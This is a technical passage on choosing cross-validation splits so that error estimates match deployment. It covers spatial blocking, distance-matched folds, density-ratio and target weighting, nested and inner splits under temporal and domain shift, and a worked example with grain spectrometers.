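Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument on a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin, using an existing map of forest biomass as the truth. They drew 500 cells, trained a random forest on 28 inputs such as climate and soil, and compared several estimates of its error with its true error over the whole area. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling designs: a regular grid, a simple random sample, and a sample in clusters.

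A separate probability sample gave unbiased error estimates under all three sampling designs (grid, random and clustered). Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and random samples but underestimated the error for the clustered one. Spatial cross-validation and buffered leave-one-out overestimated the error under every design, and the buffered version did so greatly.

The buffer's radius explains much of that pessimism. When $n$ points lie at random in an area $A$, the average distance from a cell to the nearest point is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A/n}$, ignoring edges. For 500 points in this area, this is about 28 km. The buffered test removed every training point within 350 km, more than 12 times as far. A circle of that radius in the middle of the area covers about a quarter of it.

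The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using such a wide buffer on an evenly sampled map, but weaker evidence against blocking in general, because it included only two spatial methods and one exclusion distance. Wadoux and colleagues set that distance slightly above the range of autocorrelation in the biomass data, following Ploton and colleagues' procedure.

The alternative they prefer, a probability sample, requires new measurements and can include only cases that already exist. A forester can visit randomly chosen plots, but the mill can't take a random sample of next year's wheat.

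### Two definitions of the true error

In their own simulation, Roberts and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They generated 100 artificial landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, in which a species' abundance depended on four environmental variables, and trained a random forest on each. Random cross-validation underestimated the error, while spatial blocks and buffers gave estimates much closer to the true error.

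Roberts and colleagues defined the true error as the error on the other 99 landscapes, whereas Wadoux and colleagues defined it as the error over the rest of the same map. This difference explains much of their disagreement. A buffer as wide as the range of autocorrelation gave about the right error estimate for a new landscape, but a buffer chosen by a similar rule was far too wide for filling gaps in the Amazon map. Roberts and colleagues measured autocorrelation in the model's errors, while Wadoux and colleagues measured it in the biomass itself, so the two rules weren't identical.

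The two positions are closer than the title of the 2021 paper suggests. Roberts and colleagues accept that a random split may give a fair estimate of error when a model will predict only within the places, periods or groups it trained on. To limit unwanted extrapolation, they advise using blocks no larger than necessary, keeping as much data as possible for training, and spreading the range of conditions evenly across the folds. In their simulation, blocked estimates were closest to the true error when test sites whose conditions were missing from the training data were left out.

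Another of their simulations suggests that a split can overstate the error and still choose well between models. They generated body masses for 50 related species whose true relation to latitude was a curve with three parameters, then chose among eight regressions of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation was among the methods that found the correct form in only 12% to 18% of the simulations. When these methods failed, they usually picked a curve that was too complex. Blocked cross-validation, which held out groups of related species, performed well, even in its five-fold version, which overestimated the error. However, a more complex curve might still be useful for predicting the body masses of familiar species, which is a different goal from finding the true relation.

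### From interpolation to extrapolation

Interpolation means predicting between sampled places, and extrapolation means predicting for a new region. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer argue that most maps fall between the two. A map can lie entirely within the outer boundary of its samples and still have large gaps between them, and a cell in the middle of a gap poses much the same problem as a cell in a new region.

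They place a map on this continuum by comparing two sets of distances: from each training point to the nearest other training point, and from each map cell to the nearest training point. Let $G_{\text{train}}(r)$ and $G_{\text{map}}(r)$ be the shares of these distances that are no longer than $r$. The difference between the two sets is the Wasserstein statistic:

$$W = \int_0^\infty \left|G_{\text{train}}(r) - G_{\text{map}}(r)\right|\,dr$$

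When the two sets have the same number of distances, $W$ is the average absolute difference between distances of the same rank. Suppose four training points lie 2, 3, 5 and 10 km from their nearest neighbours, and four map cells lie 5, 10, 20 and 45 km from the nearest training point. The differences are 3, 7, 15 and 35 km, so $W$ is 15 km. A value near zero means that random folds already test the model at realistic distances.

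The three researchers repeated the Amazon experiment 100 times with each of four sampling designs to see how each type of split performs along the continuum. They also tested a third kind of cross-validation, described below, which chooses folds to match the distances on the map.

| Where the training points are | Test distances with random folds | Test distances with spatial blocks | Error estimate with distance-matched folds |
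|---|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole map | About right | Much too long | Reliable |
| Missing from some areas | Too short | Much too long | Reliable |
| In clusters | Too short | Much too long | Reliable |
| Outside the region to predict | Too short | Closer to the map's | Too low |

The errors mostly followed the distances. Random folds estimated the error well for the random sample but tended to underestimate it elsewhere. Spatial blocks greatly overestimated the error when the training points were random or nearly so. In the new region, every form of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, made the model look too accurate. Even with the same model and inputs, a blocked split can therefore be too pessimistic for one map and too optimistic for another.

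Distance fails as a guide in the new region because conditions there may be unlike any in the training data. The researchers recommend restricting the map and its reported accuracy to the "area of applicability". An analyst calculates how much each cell's inputs differ from those of the most similar training record, and excludes cells that differ more than the test points differed from their training data during cross-validation. The error estimates were closer to the true error within that area. The area is much smaller for random folds than for the other methods, because random folds test the model only on cases similar to its training data. A low error from a random split can therefore be correct for only a small part of the map.

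### Matching the distances

Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, describe the method behind the distance-matched folds. Its full name is k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching. It needs the training locations, the locations to predict and the number of folds $k$, and it works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each prediction location to the nearest training point, and from each training point to the nearest other training point.
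2. Test whether the distances between training points are significantly shorter. If they aren't, use ordinary random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters by location. Try up to 100 different numbers of clusters, from $k$ (a few large clusters) to the number of training points (each point on its own).
4. For each number of clusters, merge the clusters into $k$ folds, placing neighbouring clusters in different folds.
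5. For each set of folds, measure the distance from every test point to the nearest training point outside its fold. Keep the set whose distances are closest to those in prediction, as measured by $W$.

The procedure produces folds that range from random to large blocks, depending on the map, so the analyst no longer has to choose a block size.

In a simulation on the Iberian Peninsula with 100 training points, kNNDM gave reasonably reliable error estimates under all five sampling designs. Random folds failed when the points were clustered, and ordinary spatial folds usually overestimated the error. Poorer matches also tended to give poorer estimates, with $W$ accounting for 66% of the variation in the gap between the estimated and true RMSE. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, $W$ accounted for only 28%, and kNNDM underestimated the error when the 5,000 training points were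 strongly clustered. The group suggests that differences in the inputs, which geographic distance doesn't capture, may matter more across a continent.

Using fewer folds allows larger blocks, and so a better match for strongly clustered data, but leaves less data for training. In the Iberian simulation, two folds gave the best match for strongly clustered points but overestimated the error, and four or six folds worked better. Changing the number of folds changes both distance and training size, and the size-matched control in the rice study was designed to separate these two effects.

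The method also requires the analyst to know the prediction area before training, and the area must stay the same. If the area is far from all the training points, there may be no way to split the data that produces long enough distances.

### Weighting the test errors

Instead of changing which cases the model is tested on, an analyst can change how much each one counts. Let $T$ describe a prediction task, for example by its distance from the training data, and let $\bar L(T)$ be the model's average loss on tasks of that kind. If $p_{\text{map}}(T)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(T)$ are the shares of such tasks on the map and in the test data, the deployment error is

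$$\sum_T p_{\text{map}}(T)\,\bar L(T) = \sum_T p_{\text{test}}(T)\,\frac{p_{\text{map}}(T)}{p_{\text{test}}(T)}\,\bar L(T)$$

The fraction on the right is the density ratio. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each test loss by this ratio before averaging, so a task that is three times as common on the map as in the test data gets a weight of three.

#### An example with two distance classes

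Suppose two models have these invented average losses:

| | Near the training data | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 12 |
| Model B | 6 | 9 |

Of 100 test cases, 20 are far from the training data under random folds and 90 are far under spatial blocks. On the map, 30% of the cells are far from the training data.

| Cases | Share that are far | Model A | Model B | Lower error |
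|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 20% | 5.6 | 6.6 | A |
| Spatial blocks | 90% | 11.2 | 8.7 | B |
| The map | 30% | 6.4 | 6.9 | A |

Random folds underestimate both models' errors but rank the models correctly. Spatial blocks rank them incorrectly because they give most of the weight to far cells, which make up less than a third of the map. The two models tie when 40% of the cells are far. If the true share were 50%, B would be better and random folds would rank the models incorrectly.

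To correct the random-fold result, the analyst divides the map's shares by the test shares. Near cases get a weight of $0.70/0.80 = 0.875$ and far cases get $0.30/0.20 = 1.5$. For model A, the weighted error is

$$\frac{80 \times 0.875 \times 4 + 20 \times 1.5 \times 12}{100} = 6.4$$

The same calculation gives 6.9 for model B. Weighting the results from spatial blocks also gives 6.4 and 6.9, with weights of $0.70/0.10 = 7$ for near cases and $0.30/0.90 \approx 0.33$ for far ones. Both splits give the right answer if each contains some cases of each kind and the average losses in the table hold under both.

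They are not equally precise, though. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. The effective sample size is 94 for the random folds and 20 for the blocks, because most of the weight in the blocked test falls on 10 near cases. An analyst with only those 10 cases could easily get the order of A and B wrong by chance.

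#### Calibrating to known totals

Two classes are easy to count, but in real tasks the map and the test cases also differ in altitude, population density and other inputs. The number of combinations grows quickly, and many contain few or no test cases. A classifier trained on equal numbers of map cells and test cases to tell them apart can estimate the density ratio. If it gives a probability $p$ that a case comes from the map, the estimated ratio is $p/(1-p)$. With many inputs, these estimates can be unstable, since a case with $p$ close to 1 gets a very large weight.

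The target-weighted cross-validation of Brenning and Suesse avoids estimating the full ratio. It uses calibration weighting, a method from survey statistics, to match a few known totals. The analyst divides distance and each chosen input into classes and counts the share of map cells in each class. These shares are the margins, $m$. If $g(T_i)$ records which classes test case $i$ belongs to, the weights must satisfy

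$$\sum_i w_i\,g(T_i) = m \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Analysts usually find such weights by raking. They start with equal weights and rescale them so that the distance classes have the right shares. Rescaling again to match population density slightly disturbs the distance shares, so they repeat both steps until the weights barely change. The deployment estimate is then $\sum_i w_i L_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss on test case $i$.

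Matching the margins is easier than matching every combination, but the weighted test data can have the right shares of distant cells and of rural cells and still have the wrong share of cells that are both. If that last share is wrong and a model does unusually badly on distant rural cells, the estimate will be inaccurate.

The test data must also include cases at both short and long distances from the training data, because weighting can only change the proportions of cases that are present. Brenning and Suesse therefore use buffered leave-one-out with a range of radii, whereas the single wide buffer in the Amazon experiment produced only distant test cases. They suggest keeping at least about 80% of the training data each time to limit the effect of training on less data.

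### How well target weighting works

Brenning and Suesse tested the method on artificial maps with 200 training points. The variance of the unexplained part of the outcome rose fourfold from west to east. The points were placed at random, in ten clusters, or concentrated towards one end of this gradient. They used a random forest and regression-kriging, which fits a linear regression and then adjusts its predictions using the errors at nearby points. They repeated each setting 100 times and compared the estimates with the true error on a grid of 10,000 cells.

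Only target weighting and importance weighting, each combined with buffers, were nearly unbiased for both models under all three designs. Random folds gave overly optimistic estimates for the clustered and concentrated samples. Leave-one-block-out tended to give overly pessimistic estimates, especially for the random and concentrated samples. Distance matching corrected the bias for the clustered sample but not for the concentrated one, where the main problem was training points from unrepresentative conditions.

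The simulation favoured weighting in one respect, because the weights always used the input that determined both where the concentrated samples lay and how hard each place was to predict. Adding irrelevant inputs did little harm to the average estimate, but no version left out the important one. In practice, an analyst may not have recorded the variable that made the sample unrepresentative.

More detailed matching also reduced precision. For the clustered samples, matching only distance reduced the effective sample size to 80% of the original. Matching distance and the west-east gradient reduced it to 58%, and the most detailed scheme to 13%.

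In another simulation, which used artificial species and real climate data, Brenning and Suesse found that the bias of some estimates, including ordinary leave-one-out, differed between the random forest and linear regression. They warn that this could mislead benchmark studies. Unequal biases can reverse a ranking, just as unequal optimism gaps can.

#### Nitrogen dioxide in Germany

The monitoring stations behind the nitrogen dioxide map described earlier were unrepresentative of the mapped area. Brenning and Suesse predicted the 2018 annual averages on a 2 km grid, using a random forest and regression-kriging. A linear model left three times as much variance unexplained in urban areas as in rural ones. Target weighting and importance weighting gave error estimates typically 15% to 35% lower than the other methods did. Spatial blocks didn't help because they included longer distances but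 still overrepresented densely populated places.

The argument that the lower figures are correct is convincing, but no probability sample of the German countryside was available to check it. The estimate also relies on little data. Matching all the inputs and distances reduced the effective sample size from 503 to 63, whereas correcting only for the excess of stations in the most densely populated 2% of the country would reduce it to about 260.

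The case provides no clear evidence of a rank reversal. Brenning and Suesse estimated the error of both models under each method, but they discuss the size of the errors and do not conclude whether the random forest and regression-kriging swapped ranks.

*Aligning Model Validation with Deployment*, a short account of the study, reports that weighting the results of ordinary random cross-validation also worked acceptably for the German map, but was biased in other simulated scenarios. The buffers matter most when many map cells are farther from the nearest training point than any test case in a random split.

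### What weights cannot correct

The density ratio has $p_{\text{test}}(T)$ in its denominator, so the weight is undefined for any kind of task that occurs on the map but never in the test data. In the example with two distance classes, a test with no far cases would measure model A's near error of 4 but not its far error of 12. Giving more weight to the most distant of the near cases wouldn't fix this. Target weighting has the same limitation, and so does distance matching when no division of the data produces long enough distances.

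An analyst can get some warning of this problem by training a classifier to tell the available records from deployment cases, a technique called adversarial validation. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) uses it to measure how different the two sets are. As the dissimilarity increased, spatial methods became more accurate and outperformed random cross-validation. At a dissimilarity of 90% or more, no method gave an accurate estimate. The only reliable solutions then are to collect data from the missing conditions or restrict where the model is used.

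Weights based on inputs also can't correct for concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. They adjust how often each kind of task occurs but rely on the average loss on each kind, $\bar L(T)$, being the same in deployment as in the test. In the wheat table, for example, a model trained and tested on the 2023 samples makes no errors, because protein follows the reading exactly within a season. Reweighting those test samples to match the 2024 readings still gives an estimated error of zero, because every loss is zero, but the actual error in 2024 is 0.7 points on every sample.

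Leave-one-season-out does reveal that error, because it measures losses across a change of season instead of assuming that they stay the same. Concept shift is common across batches, seasons and instruments, so weighting there supplements a blocked split rather than replacing it. The mill can still weight its blocked-split and random-split results by the shares of new and familiar lots it expects, as in the deployment-error calculation at the start.

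This requires the mill to know the proportions, which is easier for a map than for a future harvest. Brenning and Suesse suggest that the same framework could cover forecasts, with time since the training data replacing distance. But if conditions keep changing, past data may not show how common each kind of task will be or how large the losses on it will be.

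## Splits for choosing a model and splits for reporting its error

An analyst uses an inner split to choose a model and its settings, usually by comparing dozens of candidates, and then an outer split to estimate the finished model's error. The estimate is good when the outer test set matches deployment. Afterwards the analyst fits the version that goes into use, which may not require a split.

The data used to choose a model can't also be used to report its error, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each estimated error is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest estimate will be about 0.037 too low on average.

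### Nested cross-validation with blocks

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection process inside every round of testing. Suppose the mill has data from five seasons and wants to choose the number of PLS components for use in a sixth. With seasons as blocks at both levels, the procedure is:

1. Set one season aside as the outer test block.
2. Hold out each of the other four seasons in turn. Fit every candidate setting on the remaining three and measure its error on the held-out one.
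3. Choose the setting with the lowest average error over those four tests, and refit the model with it on all four seasons.
4. Measure the refitted model's error on the season from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until every season has been the outer test block, and report the average of the five errors.
6. To get the model for use, carry out steps 2 and 3 on all five seasons.

The number of components selected may differ across the five rounds, so the reported error describes the selection procedure rather than one setting. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, also accepts a different last step, in which the analyst uses a rule fixed in advance to pick the final setting from those selected on the inner splits. In either case, the analyst must not use the outer scores to change the procedure.

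*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) points out that preprocessing can cause leakage even when blocks are kept whole, so it should also be done inside the folds.

The number of training runs grows quickly. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), a study of brain recordings, uses ten outer and ten inner folds of people, so it trains each network 100 times. Holding out one person at a time at both levels takes $N(N-1)$ training runs for $N$ people, or 870 for 30 people. Each extra setting multiplies the total. Putting several people in each fold reduces the number of runs, but more computing can't help a mill with only three seasons of data, because each inner model would train on a single season.

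### Blocking only the outer level

Analysts sometimes block the outer split and leave the inner one random. According to *Model validation in machine learning*, this is valid if the rows are independent, such as when each row is a different person. Otherwise the inner split can favour settings that rely on blocks the model has seen in training, even though the outer score contains no leakage.

The block-offset model from earlier, with an offset variance of 1, shows the consequence.

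| Inner split | Model chosen | Inner error | Error on the outer test blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Flexible | 1.19 | 2.59 |
| Blocked | Rigid | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The reported error is correct in both rows, but the analyst chooses the worse model when using the random inner split. The analyst can't tell this from the outer score without seeing how the rejected model would have done on the outer blocks.

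The choice of inner split doesn't always matter. In the MRI study, leave-one-site-out testing gave an AUC of 0.71 whether the inner split was random or blocked by site.

### A random inner split on future data

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found a case in which using the random inner split led to better models. They used the eight timestamped datasets of the TabReD benchmark, whose standard split uses the oldest records for training, later ones for validation and the newest for testing. Cai and Ye kept the same test period and changed only how they divided the earlier records into training and validation data.

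Dividing those records at random improved all 11 models in the main comparison, by an average of 2.17% (a higher AUC or a lower root mean square error, depending on the dataset). Every test record was still later than all the non-test records, so no future data leaked into training.

To find the cause, they compared pairs of splits that differed in one respect, using three neural models:

| Change to the split | What stayed the same | Average change in performance |
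|---|---|---|
| Training data closer to the test period | Validation and test data | +1.62% |
| Validation data further from the training data, so that the gap is more like the gap to the test period | Training and test data | +0.59% |
| Validation data from before the training period instead of after it | Distance from training to test data, and size of the validation gap | −0.91% |

The largest effect came from training lag. A time-ordered inner split holds out the newest records for validation, so the model never trains on the data most like the cases it will have to predict. The second effect, validation bias, arises when the validation records come soon after the training records but the test records come much later. The analyst then chooses settings for a smaller shift than the one between the training and test records.

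The averages depend heavily on two datasets, one on house prices and one on whether shoppers redeem an offer. These two account for nearly all of the 1.62% average gain from newer training data. The gain averaged less than 0.1% on the other six, so training lag is a serious problem for only some datasets. For some models, the gain from the random inner split also comes mostly from these two datasets. The split improved XGBoost by more than 7% on each of them, made it 2% worse at predicting loan defaults, and improved it by an average of about 0.3% on the other five.

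#### Instability and a better time split

The standard deviation of the scores was also an average of 154% higher under the random split than under TabReD's time split. This average exaggerates the typical change, which was 616% for LightGBM and 456% for XGBoost, whose scores barely varied under the time split, but close to zero for three of the neural networks. Cai and Ye calculated the random-split standard deviation over three splits with 15 training runs each, so it includes variation between splits as well as between runs, while the time-split figure includes only variation between runs. An analyst who draws one random split does face that extra uncertainty, but the increase doesn't mean that training itself became less stable.

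Their own time split reverses the usual order by training on the newest records and validating on the oldest, with a gap similar to the one between training and test data. The average improvement was 2.18%, almost the same as for the random split, and the standard deviation rose by only 17%. Validating backwards assumes the data change at a similar rate throughout. It works less well when records are unevenly spread over time, as in the housing and shopping data.

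The inner split also changed the ranking, even though the test records stayed the same. The next table lists seven of the 11 models with their average rank among all 11. TabM is an ensemble of neural networks, CatBoost and LightGBM are versions of boosted trees, and MLP-PLR is the network that expands each number into a longer vector. ModernNCA and TabR look up similar training records.

| Model | TabReD's time split | Random inner split | Cai and Ye's time split |
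|---|---|---|---|
| TabM | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| XGBoost | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| CatBoost | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| MLP-PLR | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| LightGBM | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| ModernNCA | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TabR | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

TabM ranks first with TabReD's split, and CatBoost ranks first with Cai and Ye's. Six of the 55 pairs of models switch order between the two rankings, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.78. The exact order is uncertain because many of the differences in average rank are about one place and the averages cover only eight datasets.

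TabReD found that models which look up past records do poorly under time splits. Part of that weakness may come from an inner split that withholds the most useful records. ModernNCA rose from sixth place to fourth with the random inner split, but TabR did not rise.

### Why BeyondArena found the opposite

The BeyondArena benchmark normally uses grouped inner splits for grouped data and time-based ones for data with a time order. *Beyond IID* reports that replacing these with random inner splits lowered performance on average but did not change the ranking of the models (tau of 1.00).

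That tau is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment covered only three models (a linear model, LightGBM and ExtraTrees, a relative of the random forest) and one outer split per dataset. Two random rankings of three models would match one time in six. Some variants did change places. A tuned ensemble of ExtraTrees beat an untuned LightGBM only with random inner splits.

The studies may disagree about performance because of how BeyondArena builds its time folds and final models, though neither study tested this explanation. BeyondArena divides the training period into intervals, usually eight, and holds out each in turn, so seven of the eight fold models train on the newest interval. It then averages the predictions of all the fold models, which together have trained on every record. A random inner split can't provide much newer training data than that, so it loses the main advantage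 it had in Cai and Ye's experiment. The remaining difference is in the choice of settings, and interval folds at least test each setting on a period that was absent from training.

Cai and Ye's results partly support this explanation. Once their own time split had removed the training lag, the random split no longer had an advantage on average. Compared with TabReD's split, their time split improved a linear model by 1.64% and the random split improved it by 1.44%. For LightGBM, the improvements were 2.14% and 1.73%. A random forest did better with the random split, improving by 2.50% against 2.17%. Similarly, in BeyondArena, non-random inner splits clearly helped the linear model and LightGBM but hardly helped ExtraTrees.

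However, removing the lag only made the two kinds of split perform equally well in Cai and Ye's overall average, whereas BeyondArena's non-random splits did better than random ones. BeyondArena's experiment combined time-ordered and grouped datasets, so some of that advantage may come from the grouped datasets, where models that recognise the groups score better under a random inner split.

### Selection rules for unseen domains

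Researchers in domain generalisation train models on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and test them on a domain absent from training. Each domain is a block, so the outer split, used to report error, is always blocked. The inner split, used to choose a model, varied from paper to paper, and many papers didn't report it.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three rules for selecting a model on seven image datasets. Training-domain validation holds out random images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, then retrains the chosen configuration on all the training domains. Oracle selection uses data from the test domain. An analyst can't do that in practice, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

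"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tested nine training methods with 20 random hyperparameter settings each and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever rule was used to choose the model. Oracle selection, which chooses models using data from the test domain, gave the highest accuracy. Choosing models with a random split, which holds out some data from every training domain, beat choosing them with a blocked split, which holds out a whole training domain, by about 3.5 points on average.

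The ranking of the methods depended on the rule used to choose a model. CORAL and MMD train a network so that its internal features have similar distributions in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same classifier works best in every domain.

| Selection rule | Best method | IRM's place | Best method without Colored MNIST | IRM's place without it |
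|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | CORAL | 8th | CORAL | 8th |
| Leave-one-domain-out | MMD | 6th | CORAL | 6th |
| Oracle | MMD | 2nd | CORAL | 9th |

Much of this reordering comes from one artificial dataset, as the last two columns show. Colored MNIST consists of tinted handwritten digits, and the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. Oracle selection raised IRM's accuracy on this dataset from 51.8% to 70.2%, enough to lift IRM to second place overall. On the six other datasets, CORAL comes first under all three rules, and IRM no longer ranks high under oracle selection.

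The same dataset accounts for most of the blocked inner split's deficit relative to the random inner split, which shrinks from 3.5 points to about 1.1 without it. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out removes much of the training data. It also leaves a method such as IRM with no second domain to compare. A mill with three seasons would have the same problem in its inner split. *OoD-Bench* instead tunes on a separate domain that matches neither the training data nor the test data, which works only if such a domain is available.

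#### Later work on selection rules

Random inner splits remain common. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from wearable sensors, reports that most studies in its field use training-domain validation. It uses this method too and adds oracle selection for comparison, but warns that accuracy on familiar domains may not match accuracy on a new one. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends that researchers who select on test data use several test domains, because settings are harder to fit to several domains at once than to one.

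Other selection rules use more than accuracy. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) describes one that discards models below an accuracy threshold and then picks the remaining model with the best-calibrated predictions on the training domains.

A rule for selecting models can overfit the data used to design it. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) separates choosing a configuration from designing the rule that chooses it. Its rule shortlists configurations by training-domain validation, then ranks them by a smoothed leave-one-domain-out score. The design drew on complete test results from two image benchmarks, so good performance on those two would be weak evidence that the rule works elsewhere. The fair test is whether it beats ordinary training-domain validation on datasets that played no part in its design. Likewise, an analyst who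 tries several inner splits and keeps the one with the best outer score needs separate data to test that choice.

### Refitting the final model

After choosing the settings, an analyst can refit one model on all the data, average the models from the inner folds, or keep a single fold's model. Refitting on all the data would remove the training lag in Cai and Ye's experiment, because it would put the newest records back in the training set.

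Modellers often stop training neural networks and boosted trees when the validation error stops falling, but refitting on all the data leaves none for validation. They then have to reuse the number of training steps from the earlier folds, which may not suit the larger dataset. This is one reason BeyondArena averages its fold models instead of refitting.

The evidence on whether to average the fold models or refit is mixed. *Beyond IID* cites an experiment with a neural network and LightGBM in which averaging five models clearly beat using one of the same kind, for both fold models and refits. Averaging five fold models beat a single refit for the network, but not consistently for LightGBM, and averaging five refits was mostly better than averaging five fold models. *Beyond IID* describes the question as open.

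Ecologists often keep the model from the last fold, because refitting on all the data puts neighbouring places back together in the training set. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025) compared this practice with refitting. They predicted where a small gentian grows in Norway and Sweden, training on records from 2003 to 2018 and testing on records from 1994 to 2002. They tried 120 settings for each of four tree-based models.

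The table gives the average AUC on the earlier period. It also gives Spearman's rho between the settings' cross-validation scores and their AUCs on that period, averaged over the four models.

| Inner split | AUC, last fold | AUC, refit | Rho, last fold | Rho, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.732 | 0.740 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 200 km blocks | 0.738 | 0.740 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 422 km blocks | 0.755 | 0.739 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
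| 600 km blocks | 0.766 | 0.740 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| Clusters of similar environments | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 200 km blocks and periods | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 422 km blocks and periods | 0.692 | 0.740 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| 600 km blocks and periods | 0.707 | 0.740 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev conclude that keeping the last fold's model generally works better than refitting, with lower errors and stronger correlations, but their results support only the claim about correlations. Refitting gave the higher AUC with six of the eight splits. It also gave the lower error, which they measure as the gap between the cross-validation AUC and the test AUC, with six of the eight.

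The refit column hardly changes because each refit uses the same settings and the same data, regardless of the split. The last-fold column depends on which region was left out. The last fold may have done better in two cases only because the missing region was a poor guide to the plant's earlier distribution.

With seven of the eight splits, the correlations were higher for the last fold's model than for the refitted model. This is unsurprising, because the last fold's model contributed to the cross-validation score and the refitted model did not. A closer match between the two scores is useful for choosing settings, but it doesn't make the resulting model more accurate.

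Rho also differed widely between models, which the averages don show. With a random inner split and the last fold's model, it was 0.85 for ordinary gradient boosting but −0.42 for XGBoost and −0.47 for LightGBM, so the same split was very good for tuning one kind of boosted tree and misleading for two others. With 422 km blocks, rho was positive for all four models, though only 0.06 for the random forest. These figures come from one species and one test period, so they are weak evidence for a particular block size.

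## How to choose a split for a given deployment

Instead of copying a block size from another study, analysts can work from the planned use of their own model, in five steps:

1. List what will be new in use, such as lots, seasons, instruments or people, and which of them will be new together.
2. Hold out those units whole, with every record that belongs to them.
3. Leave the same gap in time between training and test data as there will be between training and use.
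4. Check that enough blocks remain, both for training and for testing.
5. Score all the candidate models on the same held-out blocks.

The rest of this section applies these steps to an invented company that makes spectrometers for grain mills. It has built 6 instruments and used all of them in each of the 4 seasons from 2022 to 2025. Each season it bought 50 lots of wheat, scanned one sample of each lot on every instrument and measured the protein in a laboratory. It has 200 lots and 1,200 scans, with 50 scans for each of the 24 combinations of instrument and season.

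### What will be new

The company's customers use the model in different ways, and each use needs its own test. One mill rents one of the six instruments to test stored wheat from 2025, so only the lots are new. Another rents an instrument for the 2026 harvest, which makes the season new as well. A third buys a newly built instrument for that harvest.

| New in use | Held out each time | Test scans | Training scans | Unused scans |
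|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lots | A fifth of the lots, on all instruments | 240 | 960 | 0 |
| Season and lots | One season | 300 | 900 | 0 |
| Instrument, season and lots | One instrument in one season | 50 | 750 | 400 |

A random split of the scans would not test models on new lots, because almost every test scan would share its lot and protein value with another scan in the training data.

The last row of the table uses the data least efficiently. Suppose the company tests instrument 6 in 2025:

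| | 2022 to 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments 1 to 5 | Training: 15 combinations | New season: 5 combinations |
| Instrument 6 | New instrument: 3 combinations | Both new: 1 combination |

The test set is 1/24 of the data and the training set is 15/24. The other 8/24 comes from either the test season or the test instrument, so it has to stay out of training to keep both new to the model.

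The company can still use those scans as extra test data. *ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark for predicting drug interactions, does something similar. It divides 1,900 drugs into 1,520 known and 380 new ones, trains models only on pairs of known drugs, and scores them separately on pairs with no new drug, one new drug and two. The company can likewise score one fitted model on all four cells of the grid, so differences in training size can't explain differences between the errors. It first has to set aside a fifth of the 2022 to 2024 lots on every instrument, which reduces the training set to 600 scans. Otherwise the model would have trained on other scans of the lots in the "new instrument" cell.

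### Crossed hold-outs in plant breeding

Plant breeders have used this kind of design for years, because they need predictions for new plant lines as well as new growing conditions. Acharya, Garcia-Abadillo and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction norm modeling of high-dimensional genomic and environmental data improves prediction accuracy*, predicted the performance of more than 3,200 winter wheat lines from their DNA. The lines grew in 25 environments in North Carolina, each a single location in a single year. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and observed values.

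For yield and test weight (the density of the grain), the best of the five models depended on whether the environment was new. The most complex model, which included a term for how each line responds to weather, was the most accurate in known environments, for both known and new lines. In new environments, a model without that term was narrowly the most accurate. That second model's interaction term treats environments as unrelated, so it adds nothing specific to an environment absent from training, which probably explains why simpler models came so close. The highest accuracy was 0.55 for known lines in known environments, but accuracies were only 0.10 to 0.20 for new lines in new environments.

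If an environment is defined as one location in one year, holding it out leaves other locations from that year in the training data. That suits a breeder who is adding a trial site. A breeder predicting next year's results should hold out the whole year, as the spectrometer company does, because next year's weather will be new at every site.

The models kept their order in a similar study of tomatoes. In *Multi-variant GWAS and genomic prediction dissect the genetic architecture underlying tomato fruit weight*, Topcu, Adak and colleagues (2026) predicted fruit weight for 166 varieties at four sites in Türkiye, Spain and the United States. PLS and a Bayesian linear regression consistently beat a random forest and a neural network, most clearly when varieties and sites were new. Genetic differences explained more than 92% of the variation in fruit weight, so the site had little effect on it.

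### The time gap

The company releases a model each March, and mills use it on that summer's harvest. The training data therefore never include that season or any later one. Leave-one-season-out validation breaks this condition whenever it holds out 2022, 2023 or 2024, because later seasons stay in the training data. If the instruments age steadily, a season that falls between training seasons is easier to predict than one that comes after them all.

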